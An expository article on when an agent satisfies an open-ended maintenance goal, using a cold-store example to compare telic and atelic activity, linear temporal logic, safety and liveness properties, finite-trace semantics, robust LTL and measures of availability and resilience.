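# When Does an Agent Satisfy a Goal to Keep Something True Indefinitely?

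## What is a maintenance goal, and what could count as meeting it?

A maintenance goal is a goal to keep some condition true over a period, which may have no end, such as keeping a battery charged or keeping a reactor from overheating. Maintenance goals are usually contrasted with achievement goals, such as charging the battery or shutting the reactor down, which are complete once a condition has been brought about. Computer scientists use both kinds when they specify programs, plan for robots, and write or train software agents. Linguists and philosophers study much the same contrast in ordinary human activity.

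For example, a warehouse manager might tell an agent to keep a store room below 5 °C, with no end date. The agent reads a thermometer once a minute and can switch a compressor on or off. After a day, every reading has been below 5 °C. Has the agent succeeded? Would it have succeeded after a year of such readings?

If she had told the agent to cool the room to below 5 °C, one reading below that would show it had succeeded, and she could switch it off. But she told it to keep the room below 5 °C, so even after a year of good readings it still has to do so for the next minute.

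### Activities with an end point and activities without one

English grammar treats cooling a room and keeping it cold differently. In his 1957 paper "Verbs and Times", the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs by how they run through time. Moot (2011) collects tests for telling the classes apart in *“Verbs and Times” Vendler (1957)*, lecture slides on Vendler's scheme and its later revisions. A phrase with a natural end point goes with "in", as in "John built a house in a year", and a phrase without one goes with "for", as in "John ran for an hour". So an agent can cool a room in an hour and keep it cold for an hour, but "it kept the room cold in an hour" sounds wrong. "Finish" also goes with phrases that have a natural end point. People finish building a house but only stop running, and the agent can stop keeping the room cold without ever having finished.

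The most important test here is whether an agent that is doing something has already done it. If John is running, he has already run, but if he is building a house, he has not yet built it. Likewise, an agent that is cooling the room to 5 °C has not yet cooled it to 5 °C. An agent that is keeping the room below 5 °C has already kept it there for some time, and nothing is left unfinished in the way that a half-built house is.

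Philosophers use the words "telic" and "atelic" for this difference, from the Greek *telos*, a goal or end. Kieran Setiya's *Midlife* (2017) describes telic activities as ones that "aim at terminal states" and are finished once they reach them. Walking home is over once the walker is home, while simply walking has no such endpoint. Setiya's earlier paper, *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), traces one form of midlife crisis to ends that people can exhaust, and recommends valuing atelic ends, which they cannot. To show how even success can seem like failure, it uses the example of John Stuart Mill, who at twenty imagined all his aims in life realized and found that this would not make him happy. In *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya gave MIT News the example of spending time with friends, which nobody could complete.

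Setiya is writing about what makes a life worth living, but the structure of his point also applies to maintenance goals. If an activity has no terminal state, there is no answer to when it will be complete, and this is not a defect in the activity. The sensible question is whether it is going on now. This suggests that an agent meets a maintenance goal at each moment while it keeps the condition true, and never completes it.

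The analogy is imperfect, though. Someone who sets out simply to walk succeeds by walking, but the agent can run the compressor flat out and still fail, because its goal is to keep the room cold. Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day* describes similar projects, whose value people can realize at each moment "but never for good". It calls them only weakly atelic, since their aim remains distinct from the activity. Because of this distinction, the room can be cold without the agent having kept it cold. In January, for example, it may stay at 2 °C with the agent unplugged. The formal definitions below cover only whether the condition holds, not whether the agent is responsible for it.

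### States, traces and policies

To compare answers precisely, we need a way to write down what happened. A state is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In the store room example, it gives the temperature, the position of the door, and whether the compressor is on. A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of states they pass through, written s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with one state per minute in the example. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) uses a simpler version that records only which basic facts are true in each state. A trace of the store room might then read "cold, door shut", then "cold, door open", then "door open". A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, such as "run the compressor whenever the reading is 4 °C or higher". One policy can lead to many traces, because it does not determine the weather or who opens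 the door.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, is a formal language for statements about infinite traces. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Let p and q be conditions that are true or false in each state.

| Operator | True at step i when | Store-room example |
|---|---|---|
| ○p ("next p") | p is true at step i + 1 | The compressor will be on at the next reading |
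| □p ("from now on, p") | p is true at step i and at every later step | The room is below 5 °C at this and every later reading |
| ◇p ("now or later, p") | p is true at step i or at some later step | The room is below 5 °C at this reading or some later one |
| p U q ("p until q") | q is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j | The room stays below 5 °C until a lorry collects the stock |

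A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. If p stands for "the room is below 5 °C", then □p expresses the manager's open-ended instruction and ◇p expresses the achievement goal of getting the room cold. The two operators are duals, because p is true from now on exactly when "not p" is never true, now or later.

The "until" formula requires the lorry to come eventually, which "until" in ordinary speech does not always imply. If the lorry never comes, the formula is false even if the room stays cold for ever. Logicians therefore also use a "weak until", under which the agent must keep the room cold until the lorry comes, or for ever if it never does.

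Two equivalences make the contrast between achieving and maintaining quite concrete:

- ◇p is equivalent to "p, or ○◇p"
- □p is equivalent to "p, and ○□p"

After one good reading, ◇p is satisfied, because its first alternative is true and nothing that happens later can change that. For □p, the same reading satisfies only the first half. The second half is □p again, one step later, so a good reading never makes the remaining task smaller. This is why "finished keeping the room cold" sounds odd.

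The formula is also stricter than the English. Moot remarks that nobody minds if a person who "read for two hours" left the room for two minutes in between. But one minute at 5.1 °C makes □p permanently false. Someone who means to allow such lapses can use a weaker formula, such as □◇p, which requires only that the room be cold infinitely often.

### Three readings of "keep it below 5 °C"

On the finite-interval reading, the agent meets the goal if the condition held at every moment of a stated finite interval. Suppose the manager adds "throughout March". On the last night of the month, she can check the log and declare the goal met if no reading reached 5 °C. If a reading on 12 March was 6 °C, she can declare the goal failed that day. Linguists have noticed that adding a duration has the same effect on descriptions of activities. According to Moot, "for an hour" gives an activity an end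 point it lacked, because an hour is a definite period, but the vague "for hours" does not. The interval ensures that the manager can eventually judge whether the goal was met, but the goal now ends on 31 March, so an agent that lets the room warm on 1 April has not violated it. If the manager chose March only to have something to check, she has replaced her original instruction with a different one.

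The infinitary reading leaves the instruction unchanged, but no finite part of the trace can establish success, because the whole infinite trace decides whether the agent meets the goal. The temperature reading of 6 °C on 12 March still shows failure, while a clean log, whether on 31 March or after a century, shows only that the agent has not failed yet. This is how LTL interprets □p, and it is the most literal reading of "indefinitely". It can seem perverse that no one could ever truthfully announce that the agent has succeeded. Setiya's distinction partly answers this objection, because the announcement would mean that the agent had finished, and this is not the kind of goal that can be finished.

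The continuous-satisfaction reading is based on this reply. On this reading, the agent is meeting the goal at each moment it maintains the condition, but it never completes the goal. If the log is clean on 31 March, the correct report is that the agent "is meeting" the goal, in the present tense. The readings differ most clearly over the lapse of 12 March. Because of the lapse, the trace fails □p from its first step, and nothing the agent does on the 13th can change that. On the continuous reading, the agent was meeting the goal on the 11th, was not meeting it during the lapse, and is meeting it again once the room is cold.

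The continuous reading is the natural one for daily use, and it matches how a manager would talk. But passing now implies little about passing later. A room at 4.9 °C with a dying compressor passes, as does a room at 2 °C with a new one. An agent that aimed only to pass at this moment would have no reason to call the engineer. An agent that aims to pass now and at every later moment does have a reason, but it is then aiming at □p. The continuous reading is therefore better suited to reporting on an agent than to telling it what to plan for, and anyone who states such a goal may want a different reading for the objective.

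### Safety and liveness

On the infinitary reading, we can observe an agent fail at a particular time, but we can never observe it succeed. Computer scientists have studied this asymmetry for half a century, in work on programs made of several processes running at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided what one must prove about such programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm, so a requirement that a lamp never turn green is a safety property.

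Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the formal definition of liveness, alongside one of safety. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that comply with it. (For a program that halts, they repeat its final state for ever.) Their definitions come to this:

- A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation whatever would comply.
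- A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that complies.

If a trace violates □p, then at some step k the room was at 5 °C or above. The beginning of the trace, up to and including step k, contains that reading, so every continuation of it also violates □p. Hence □p is a safety property.

Any finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy ◇p by adding a state in which the room is below 5 °C, followed by any states at all. So ◇p is a liveness property, provided that a cold state is possible.

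□p is not a liveness property, because no continuation can satisfy it after one warm reading. A room that stays at 12 °C for ever violates ◇p, but the violation does not become final at any step, so ◇p is not a safety property. According to Alpern and Schneider, the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. Many properties are neither, such as "below 5 °C until the lorry comes", which combines a safety property (no warm reading before the lorry) with a liveness property (the lorry comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property in this way.

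A safety property is a requirement whose violation always shows up in finite time, and a liveness property is one that can still be met after any finite course of events. The maintenance formula □p is a safety property and the achievement formula ◇p is a liveness property, but adding a deadline can make an achievement goal a safety property. If "Get the room below 5 °C within two hours" is violated, the violation shows up at the two-hour mark and cannot be undone.

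An infinite trace satisfies □p exactly when none of its finite beginnings contains a breach. If the room is cold at every step, no finite beginning contains a warm reading. Conversely, if no finite beginning contains a warm reading, the room is cold at any step k, because step k lies within the beginning that runs up to k. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, uses an equivalence of this form to define a safety property. A trace satisfies such a property exactly when all its finite beginnings do, where he judges a beginning as if its last state went on forever. ◇p does not meet this definition, since a room that first gets cold at step 100 satisfies ◇p, but its first fifty steps, judged this way, do not.

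The equivalence concerns every finite beginning, and there are infinitely many. The log on any given day is only one of them, so the person with the log can't use the equivalence to confirm that the goal has been met.

### Whether it holds, whether the policy guarantees it, and whether anyone can know

The question "Does the agent satisfy the goal?" can be about a trace, a policy, or an observer's evidence, and people switch between the three without noticing.

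Whether a trace satisfies the goal depends only on its sequence of states and the chosen reading of the goal, so a trace can satisfy it by luck. For example, an agent whose thermometer is stuck at 3 °C never starts the compressor, but if the warehouse is somewhere cold enough, the trace still satisfies □p.

A policy guarantees the goal when every trace it could produce in the surroundings under consideration satisfies the goal. This is Alpern and Schneider's condition for a property to hold for a program, applied here to agents. The agent with the stuck thermometer has a policy that fails this condition if a warm spell is possible, even if one never comes. The surroundings matter because a policy that guarantees a cold room under a steady electricity supply may not guarantee one during a power cut.

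A policy can guarantee the goal without anyone knowing that it does. An observer who only watches the trace can learn from a single warm reading that it violates □p, but she cannot learn that it satisfies □p, however long she watches. Reasoning about the policy is another source of knowledge, so it may still be possible to know that an open-ended goal is satisfied.

Lamport's 1977 paper shows how to prove that a condition holds throughout a run of any length, including an endless one. The method is to check that the starting state is acceptable and that any single step from an acceptable state leads to another acceptable state. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer that can hold at most b of them, while another takes messages out. He proves that the number of messages never falls below zero or rises above b, whatever order the two processes take their steps in.

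The same method works for the store room. Suppose the room starts at 3 °C, warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute with the compressor off, and does not warm with it on. The agent runs the compressor whenever the reading is 4 °C or higher. If a reading is below 4 °C, the next is below 4.2 °C. If a reading is at least 4 °C but below 5 °C, the compressor is on and the next reading is no higher. Since the first reading is below 5 °C, every later one will be too, and the manager can know this before the first day ends.

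Liveness properties need another kind of proof, which Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument. It relies on a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. If the room starts at 12 °C and cools by at least 0.1 °C each minute until it is below 5 °C, its temperature must drop below 5 °C within 71 minutes.

Both proofs depend on their premises about the room being true. If a driver wedges the door open and the temperature rises by half a degree a minute even with the compressor running, the step from 4.8 °C no longer leads to an acceptable state. The manager then has no guarantee and must rely on the log again.

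## If the run ends, was the condition kept?

The log the manager relies on always ends, because plans run out of steps, tests finish, and someone eventually shuts the agent down. The LTL definitions above apply only to infinite traces, so they don't settle whether an agent kept the room cold over a trace that ends. Researchers have proposed several answers, which differ even when every reading in the trace was good.

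Two short traces are enough to compare them. Let p again stand for "the room is below 5 °C". The clean trace is (p, p, p, p), and the lapse trace is (p, p, not-p, p, p), with one warm reading in the middle.

### "Always" up to the last state

The simplest answer is to read □p as "p is true at every step there is". De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTL on this reading under the name LTLf. It has the same formulas as LTL, but the steps stop at a final one, called *last*:

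- □p is true at step i when p is true at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ last.
- ◇p is true at step i when p is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ last.
- ○p is true at step i when i < last and p is true at step i + 1.

So the clean trace satisfies □p and the lapse trace does not.

The third definition also changes how □p unfolds. On infinite traces, □p is equivalent to "p, and ○□p". At the last state of a finite trace, though, every formula that begins with ○ is false because there is no next step, so if the old equivalence still held, no finite trace could satisfy □p. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) therefore unfolds □p with a "weak next", written ●, which is true if there is no next step or if the formula after it is true there. □p then becomes "p, and ●□p". At the last reading, ●□p is automatically true, so under LTLf an agent completes the maintenance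 goal if every reading, including the last, is good.

Some formulas that differ greatly in LTL also become equivalent in LTLf. On an infinite trace, □◇p requires the room to be cold infinitely often, and ◇□p requires it to be cold at every step from some point on. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when p is true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. □◇p requires ◇p to be true at the last step, and since no steps follow it, p must be true there. That is also enough, because every other step comes before the last one. ◇□p requires p to be true from some step through the end of the trace, which includes the last step, and that step can be the last one itself.

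The lapse trace therefore satisfies both. A month at 12 °C with a single cold reading at the end also satisfies both, while a month of cold readings with a warm one at the end satisfies neither. A manager who wrote □◇p because she didn't mind the odd lapse would be checking only the final reading. This problem comes from nesting the two operators directly. If q stands for "the door is open", then □(q → ◇p) still has a sensible meaning on finite traces. It means that whenever the door is open, the room is cold then or later.

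Other goals become impossible to satisfy if the run ends. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give a formula that one can picture as a schedule for two compressors. The first must run at least once, the two must never run together, and whenever one runs, the other must run later. In LTL, alternating them forever satisfies the formula. No finite trace satisfies it, because the other compressor would still have to run after whichever one ran last.

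### Two ways to continue a finite trace

Another approach keeps the LTL definitions and makes the trace infinite by adding a tail. In planning, the tail usually repeats the last state for ever. Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, defend this as a natural fit for classical planning, which assumes that only the plan's actions change the world. They also prove that for formulas without "next", repeating the last state gives the same verdicts as a finite-trace semantics whose definitions match those of LTLf. So here too, the clean trace satisfies □p and the lapse trace does not.

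Assuming that the last state repeats forever is harmless for a delivered parcel, which stays delivered. But the store room needs an agent because it does not stay cold by itself, so it is strange to assume that it will stay at 4.9 °C forever after someone has unplugged the compressor. The verdict on □p is the same as in LTLf, but it is not a prediction about the room.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali study a different tail. They add a new proposition, *end*, which becomes true after the last real state and stays true forever, while every other proposition is false. This suits business processes, where the propositions stand for tasks and nobody carries out any more tasks once the process is over. They accept that repeating the last state is suitable when propositions describe the state of the world. With the *end* tail, the clean trace violates □p because p is false in every added state,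 even though the room has not warmed up.

Earlier work treated this trick as always harmless, and the 2014 paper examines when it is. It calls a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite trace, the trace satisfies the formula in LTLf exactly when the same trace, followed by the ended state repeated forever, satisfies it in LTL.

To test a formula, we first add *end* to it, so ◇p becomes ◇(p and not *end*) and □p becomes □(p or *end*). The original formula is insensitive exactly when it agrees with the rewritten version on every infinite trace in which *end* eventually becomes true and stays true, and everything else is false from then on. An ordinary LTL reasoner can check this. ◇p passes because p can't be true once *end* is, so adding "and not *end*" changes nothing. □p fails because the clean trace, with the ended state added, satisfies □(p or *end*) but not □p.

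The rewritten formula also shows what the finite reading of the manager's instruction means on an infinite trace: at every step the room must be cold or the run must be finished, and the run must eventually finish. The manager didn't ask for the run to finish, or for the room to be allowed to warm up once it does.

De Giacomo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to run the test on the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes by constraints. Seventeen of the eighteen patterns they list passed, including "every time task a occurs, task b occurs afterwards". The exception forbids tasks a and b from occurring next to each other. Its formula uses the ordinary "next", which requires a task other than b to follow a, so on a finite trace it also prevents a from being the last task. Using the weak next fixes this. □a, which requires a at every step, fails the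 test, but it is not one of the standard patterns.

Most of the patterns require a task to happen before the end or restrict what may happen around it, so added steps in which no task occurs can't violate them. Those steps can violate □a, because it requires a to be true at every step.

This makes the verdict depend on wording. Let w stand for "the room is at 5 °C or above". "Never warm", or □¬w, passes the test, because ◇w passes and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the negation of an insensitive formula is also insensitive. "Always cold", or □p, fails. Every real reading is either cold or warm, so the two instructions mean the same thing to the manager, but the clean trace followed by the ended state satisfies the first and violates the second. Likewise, "never let the reactor overheat" would still be satisfied after the trace ended, but "keep the reactor cool" would not. This seems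 a good reason not to use the ended state for conditions like temperature.

A formula that passes the test still can't always be moved between finite and endless goals. The compressor rota passes because no trace that ends can satisfy it on either reading, but an endless trace can. A programmer can conclude from the test only that tools built for infinite traces will handle a process that stops.

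### Doubt about what comes after the cut

Engineers who simulate hardware often have to judge a trace that a reset or the end of a test has cut short. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), distinguish three views of such a trace. On the weak view, the evaluator assumes that everything after the cut would have gone as the formula requires. On the strong view, the evaluator makes no such assumption, so whatever the formula requires must already have happened. On the neutral view, the evaluator judges the trace as it stands, much as in LTLf.

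The table applies each semantics to the two traces.

| Semantics | What it supposes after the last state | □p on the clean trace | □p on the lapse trace | □◇p on the lapse trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf | There are no more steps | True | False | True |
| Repeated last state | The last state, for ever | True | False | True |
| Ended state | Every proposition except *end* is false, for ever | False | False | False |
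| Weak view | Whatever the formula still needs | True | False | True |
| Neutral view | There are no more steps | True | False | True |
| Strong view | Nothing the formula still needs | False | False | False |

All six agree that the lapse trace violates □p, as one would expect of a safety property. They disagree only over the clean trace, where everything depends on what the evaluator supposes about steps that never took place. (A monitor can also decline to choose and report "inconclusive".)

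Despite its name, the neutral view favors maintenance goals over achievement goals when a run is cut short. Suppose p means that the room is warm, and every reading so far has been warm. The weak view counts ◇¬p (the room is eventually cold) as true, because a cold reading might have come later, while the neutral and strong views count it as false. But the neutral view agrees with the weak view that □p (the room is always warm) is true. LTLf uses the neutral view, so when a run ends, it counts an unbroken maintenance goal as satisfied and an unmet achievement goal as failed. This may be what the manager wants, but she should be aware of the difference if she uses LTLf.

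### Putting the end into the goal

The disagreement over the clean trace goes away if the manager specifies in the goal how long the agent must keep the room cold. Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990 for specifying real-time systems, attaches time bounds to the temporal operators. With one reading a minute, "throughout March" covers 44,640 readings, and the manager could write it as □[0, 44639] p. Once the trace has reached reading 44,639, neither its later states nor the way it ends affects whether it satisfies the goal. For the two short traces, □[0, 3] p is true on the clean trace and false on the lapse trace under every semantics in the table.

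The trace does have to cover the whole period the goal specifies. PDDL3, a version of the standard language for describing planning problems, has a constraint called "hold-during". When each step takes one unit of time, Bauer and Haslum translate it as a condition that is true at every step from n up to but not including m. Suppose the manager asks for p during steps 0 to 4 and the agent stops after the clean trace, which has only steps 0 to 3. Under LTLf, the constraint is false because step 4 doesn't exist. If the last state is repeated, the constraint is true because step 4 is a copy of step 3. Whether the agent succeeded therefore depends on a convention that the manager may never have looked at.

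An event can also mark the end, as in "keep the room below 5 °C until the lorry collects the stock". As explained earlier, "until" requires the lorry to come, but "weak until" does not. If the log stops before the lorry comes and every reading was below 5 °C, then under LTLf "p until q" is false and "p weak until q" is true.

Once the lorry has come, the two operators give the same verdict under all the semantics above. Before that, weak until has the same problem as □p, because it means "p until q, or □p". With the ended state added, a run in which the room stays cold but no lorry comes violates weak until.

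The strong "until" is a sensible choice for the manager if the agent books the lorry, because a planner trying to satisfy it must find a plan in which the lorry comes. If someone else books the lorry, the agent can keep the room perfect and still fail if the lorry never comes, so the weak "until" describes its job better.

### Plans that end in a loop

A finite plan can also describe an infinite trace, which removes the need to make up a continuation. Bauer and Haslum mention cyclic plans, which Kabanza and Thiébaux had used, as the alternative to a finite-trace semantics. In a cyclic plan, the agent carries out an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a block of actions forever. If the block returns the world to the state it was in when the block began, the whole infinite trace is known in advance, and the ordinary LTL definitions apply to it.

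Suppose the room warms by exactly 0.2 °C a minute with the compressor off and cools by exactly 0.1 °C a minute with it on. Starting from 3 °C, the agent leaves the compressor off for five minutes, which takes the room to 4 °C, then runs it for ten, which brings the room back to 3 °C. The agent repeats this cycle forever. Every cycle is the same, so checking one is enough to show that this short plan satisfies □p on the infinitary reading. A loop that alternates the machines can also satisfy the compressor rota.

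Patrizi, Lipovetzky and colleagues showed in 2011 that a classical planner, built to find finite plans, can find infinite plans of this kind for LTL goals. Their method combines the planning problem with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal.

The full state must repeat for a loop to prove that the condition can be kept indefinitely. If the compressor runs on a generator, each round returns the room to 3 °C with less fuel in the tank. The temperature log looks like a loop even though the state never recurs, and the plan fails when the tank is empty. The actions must also have predictable effects. If a driver may or may not open the door, a fixed sequence of actions isn't enough, and the agent needs a policy that responds to what happens. Camacho and colleagues extended planning for LTL goals to such cases in 2017, for both finite and infinite traces.

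### When a finite reading is a faithful substitute

Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, work out in general how verdicts on finite and infinite traces relate. For a condition p that contains no temporal operators, their results come to this:

| Goal | A finite trace satisfies it exactly when | An infinite trace satisfies it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
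| □p | at least one infinite continuation does | every finite beginning does |
| ◇p | every infinite continuation does | at least one finite beginning does |

A finite log that satisfies ◇p shows that the goal has been achieved, while one that satisfies □p shows only that success is still possible. This is a weak sense of "possible", because the continuation can be any sequence of states, including one the agent could not bring about, such as a room staying cold forever with a broken compressor.

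Artale and colleagues also show when it is safe to rephrase a goal. If two formulas are built from plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and "always", they are equivalent on finite traces exactly when they are equivalent on infinite ones. The same is true with "eventually" in place of "always". It can fail for formulas that mix the two operators, such as Bauer and Haslum's example of ◇□(p or q) and "◇□p or ◇□q". If p means that one compressor is running and q means that another is, compressors that alternate for ever satisfy the first formula but not the second. The two formulas are equivalent on finite traces extended by repeating the last state for ever.

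If a goal has a real end, such as the end of a March contract or a lorry's arrival, the finite reading is accurate as long as the trace reaches that end. The finite reading is also a sound way to look for breaches of an open-ended □p, provided that someone repeats the check with each new measurement and treats "true" as "no breach yet".

The finite reading changes the goal when a planner can choose where the trace stops. On Bauer and Haslum's definition, a plan solves a problem if its actions are executable and the resulting trace satisfies the goal. The trace always includes the initial state, so if the room starts at 3 °C, the empty plan produces a one-state trace that satisfies □p. The empty plan therefore solves "keep the room cold", both in LTLf and when the trace is extended by repeating its last state. A looping plan avoids this because it has no stopping point.

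Fixing the end rules out the empty plan, but the goal still ignores what happens afterward. If it covers only March, a plan that burns the last of the generator's fuel at midnight on the 31st is as good as one that leaves the tank half full, and if fuel costs money, it may be cheaper. Learning agents can pick up a similar habit near the time limit of a training run. If the manager wants a cold room in April too, she could extend the interval, but the same problem would arise at the end of April. She could also add a condition on the last state, such as a full tank and a working compressor.

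## How many lapses does "keep it true" allow?

An endless trace has no last state, so an agent can't plan to stop keeping p true right after it. But a single warm reading still makes □p permanently false, even if the agent cools the room again.

Most people who say "keep the room cold" would care about that difference. LTL has three weaker formulas that might express what they mean. ◇□p (cold from some point on) allows finitely many warm readings, □◇p (cold infinitely often) allows infinitely many, and ◇p requires only one cold reading. On an endless trace, □p implies ◇□p, which implies □◇p, which implies ◇p.

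### Five degrees of keeping the room cold

*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) turns these four formulas into a scale. Its logic, robust LTL, has almost the same formulas as LTL, but "always p" has five possible truth values instead of two. Each value is a string of four bits, which record in order whether □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p are true. Each formula implies the next, so a 0 never follows a 1 and only five strings are possible.

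| Value | Strongest formula that is true | What happened in the store room |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | □p | Every reading was cold |
| 0111 | ◇□p | Some readings were warm, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | □◇p | Infinitely many readings were cold and infinitely many were warm |
| 0001 | ◇p | Some readings were cold, but only finitely many |
| 0000 | None | Every reading was warm |

Only 1111 counts as true. The other values are degrees of falsehood, so the negation of any of them is 1111. If the manager has two rooms, "both are always cold" takes the lower of the two rooms' values.

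Tabuada and Neider arrive at these five by a counting argument. Suppose the verdict may depend on how many readings are cold and how many are warm, but not on their order. We can then rearrange any trace into one of a few standard shapes, such as some warm readings followed by cold ones for ever. Formulas built only from "always" and "eventually" also can't distinguish a state that occurs once from one that occurs several times in a row, so a thousand warm readings at the start are equivalent to one. That leaves five shapes: always cold, one warm reading and then always cold, alternating for ever, one cold reading and then always warm, and always warm.

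The argument depends on leaving out "next". With "next", LTL can count lapses, since p U (¬p ∧ ○□p) is true exactly when the room is warm just once. Tabuada and Neider offer further arguments for the full language, but robust LTL still separates only zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations, as Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Being Correct Is Not Enough*. In return, the designer has to supply only the formula, whereas many other measures of robustness also need costs or error functions.

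Robust LTL is most useful for goals that rest on an assumption. Suppose the manager writes □d → □p, where d stands for "the door is shut". In LTL, this formula becomes permanently true once the door opens, even if the agent then switches the compressor off for ever. In robust LTL, the implication is fully true only if □p has at least as high a value as □d. If the door is open only finitely often, the room must be warm only finitely often. If the door is open infinitely often but also shut infinitely often, the room must be cold infinitely often. When □p has the lower value, the implication takes that value, so the designer still learns what the agent guarantees.

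The extra values make checking slower. The automaton for a formula of length n can have on the order of 5ⁿ states, compared with 2ⁿ for LTL. Anevlavis and colleagues reduce this to 3ⁿ for a large class of formulas. They also mention work on monitoring robust LTL formulas while a system runs.

### What the loose formulas let through

If a room is cold only at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its trace satisfies □◇p, where p is "the room is cold", because there is always another power of two to come. By minute 1,048,576, almost two years in, the room has been cold for 21 minutes, and the share of cold minutes tends towards zero. An agent can therefore satisfy □◇p while waiting longer before each successive repair.

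◇□p rules out lapses that recur forever but allows an outage of any finite length. A room that is cold for a thousand years and warm ever after gets the value 0111, while one that is cold for a single minute every year gets only 0011. A manager with stock to protect would prefer the second room.

She also loses the ability to detect failure if she replaces □p with ◇□p or □◇p. Both are liveness properties, because whatever the log has recorded so far, the room could still be cold from tomorrow on, which would satisfy either one. She can't confirm success under any of the three goals.

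One repair is to limit how long a lapse may last. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, discuss the common specification that every request eventually gets an answer, which can be true even if waiting times grow without limit. Prompt-LTL, an extension of LTL, therefore adds an "eventually" with a bound. Let ◇≤k p mean that p is true now or within the next k steps. Then □◇≤k p is false as soon as k + 1 readings in a row are warm, so it is a safety property and the log will show any violation. The manager has to choose k, though. If she asks only that some bound exist, no log can show a violation, because a larger bound might still hold.

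Neider and colleagues also combine this operator with robust LTL, which gives □◇≤k p five possible degrees. From best to worst, the bound always holds, the bound holds from some point on, the room is cold infinitely often, the room is cold at least once, or the room is never cold. Only the first two depend on k.

A limit on repair time leaves open how much of the time the room is cold. With k = 9, one cold reading in ten is enough. Engineers call the share of time for which a system works its availability. After n readings, the share is

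f(n) = (number of cold readings among the first n) / n

and the long-run availability is the limit of f(n) as n grows. That limit may not exist. If the room is cold for 1 minute, warm for 2, cold for 4, warm for 8 and so on, f(n) swings for ever between about one third and two thirds. The manager can avoid this problem by requiring f(n) to be at least 0.99, say, for every n after some point. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) offers a definition of this kind for intervals with no end. In continuous time, where there may be no separate readings to count, it uses the proportion of time instead.

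*Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) defines frequency LTL, which attaches the share to "until". The manager could ask that the lorry come and that at least 99% of the readings before then be cold. If the share is too low when one lorry arrives, a later arrival can still satisfy the formula, provided that enough cold readings in between bring the share up to 99%. Because of this flexibility, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some infinite trace satisfies it.

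Robust LTL, repair time and availability can disagree sharply about the same room:

| Store room | Robust LTL value of "always cold" | Always cold again within 10 minutes? | Long-run share of cold readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for one minute a year | 0011 | Yes | Over 99.999% |
| Warm for a thousand years, then always cold | 0111 | No | 100% |
| Cold for one minute in ten | 0011 | Yes | 10% |
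| Outages of 1, 2, 3, … minutes, starting at minutes 10, 100, 1,000, … | 0011 | No | 100% |
| Cold only at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 0011 | No | 0% |

Outages can get longer without limit even if the condition holds 100% of the time in the long run, as long as they become rare quickly enough. It is more practical to set a minimum share of time over a fixed window. "At most 43 warm minutes in any 30 days" requires the condition to hold at least about 99.9% of the time in each window, and it is also a safety property.

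None of this takes into account how long a repair lasts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define resilience as recovering quickly and then staying recovered. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measurements in continuous time. With □ for their "always" operator, the formula is

¬p U[0, α] □[0, β) p

When evaluated at the start of a lapse, the condition requires p to become true again within time α and then stay true for a duration β. The first recovery must last, so if β is an hour, a room that warms up but dips to 4.9 °C for a minute within that hour has not recovered, even if it then warms up again.

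Chen and colleagues also score a system by a pair of numbers, one for speed of recovery and one for durability. Suppose one mechanic can patch the compressor in ten minutes, after which it runs for a day, while another needs two hours but the repair lasts a year. Neither is better on both counts, so the method keeps both pairs instead of combining each into one number. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Paoletti (2022) compute the full set of trajectories on which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. In *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to spatial resilience.

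### An inbox that other people can flood

All these measures depend only on when the condition holds, not on who changed it. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008) think this is a mistake for many maintenance goals. Their first example is a customer service department that wants its inbox kept empty. Customers add messages, and the agent processes and removes them. Let f stand for "the inbox is empty".

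Baral and colleagues reject □f because they think maintaining something involves restoring it after it has gone wrong. They think □◇f is often too strong as well. If customers send messages faster than the agent can process them, the inbox may never be empty again, however diligently the agent works. They would still say that this agent maintains an empty inbox. They also would not fault a cleaner who keeps being sent away by people using the room.

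They say the problem arises because □◇f depends only on the sequence of states, which does not show whether the agent or the environment made each change. When messages flood the inbox, □◇f is false both for an agent that would empty it within k steps if left alone and for an agent that never tries.

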